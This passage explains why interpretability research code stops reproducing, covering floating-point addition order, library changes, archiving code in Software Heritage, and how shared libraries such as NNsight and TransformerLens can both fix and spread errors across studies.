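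Code can fail even when every file survives, because it depends on other software that keeps changing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, comes with code that regenerates every number in about three minutes on an ordinary processor, but the output is guaranteed to be byte-for-byte identical only in one fixed software environment.

Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives a result that displays as 0.6. A new version of a library may add numbers in a different order, and these small differences can grow over a long training run. The audit therefore provides one command that checks for identical files in the fixed environment and another that checks on any machine whether the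 numbers are close enough. It recommends that each repository state which of these two kinds of match is guaranteed.

Dead links are easier to prevent. NeurIPS asks replicators to store their code in the Software Heritage Archive, which gives it a permanent identifier. This preserves the source code, but someone still has to preserve the trained weights and data, and update the code when its libraries change.

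When experiments share a library, one repair can fix all of them. The maintainers of NNsight, a library for inspecting and changing a model's activations, are writing tutorials that replicate recent papers. A tutorial that people keep running is more likely to keep working than a repository its authors abandoned after publication. Shared libraries can also spread errors. Ortu and colleagues and both Amsterdam teams used TransformerLens to read the models' activations, so a bug there could have affected all three studies in the same way.
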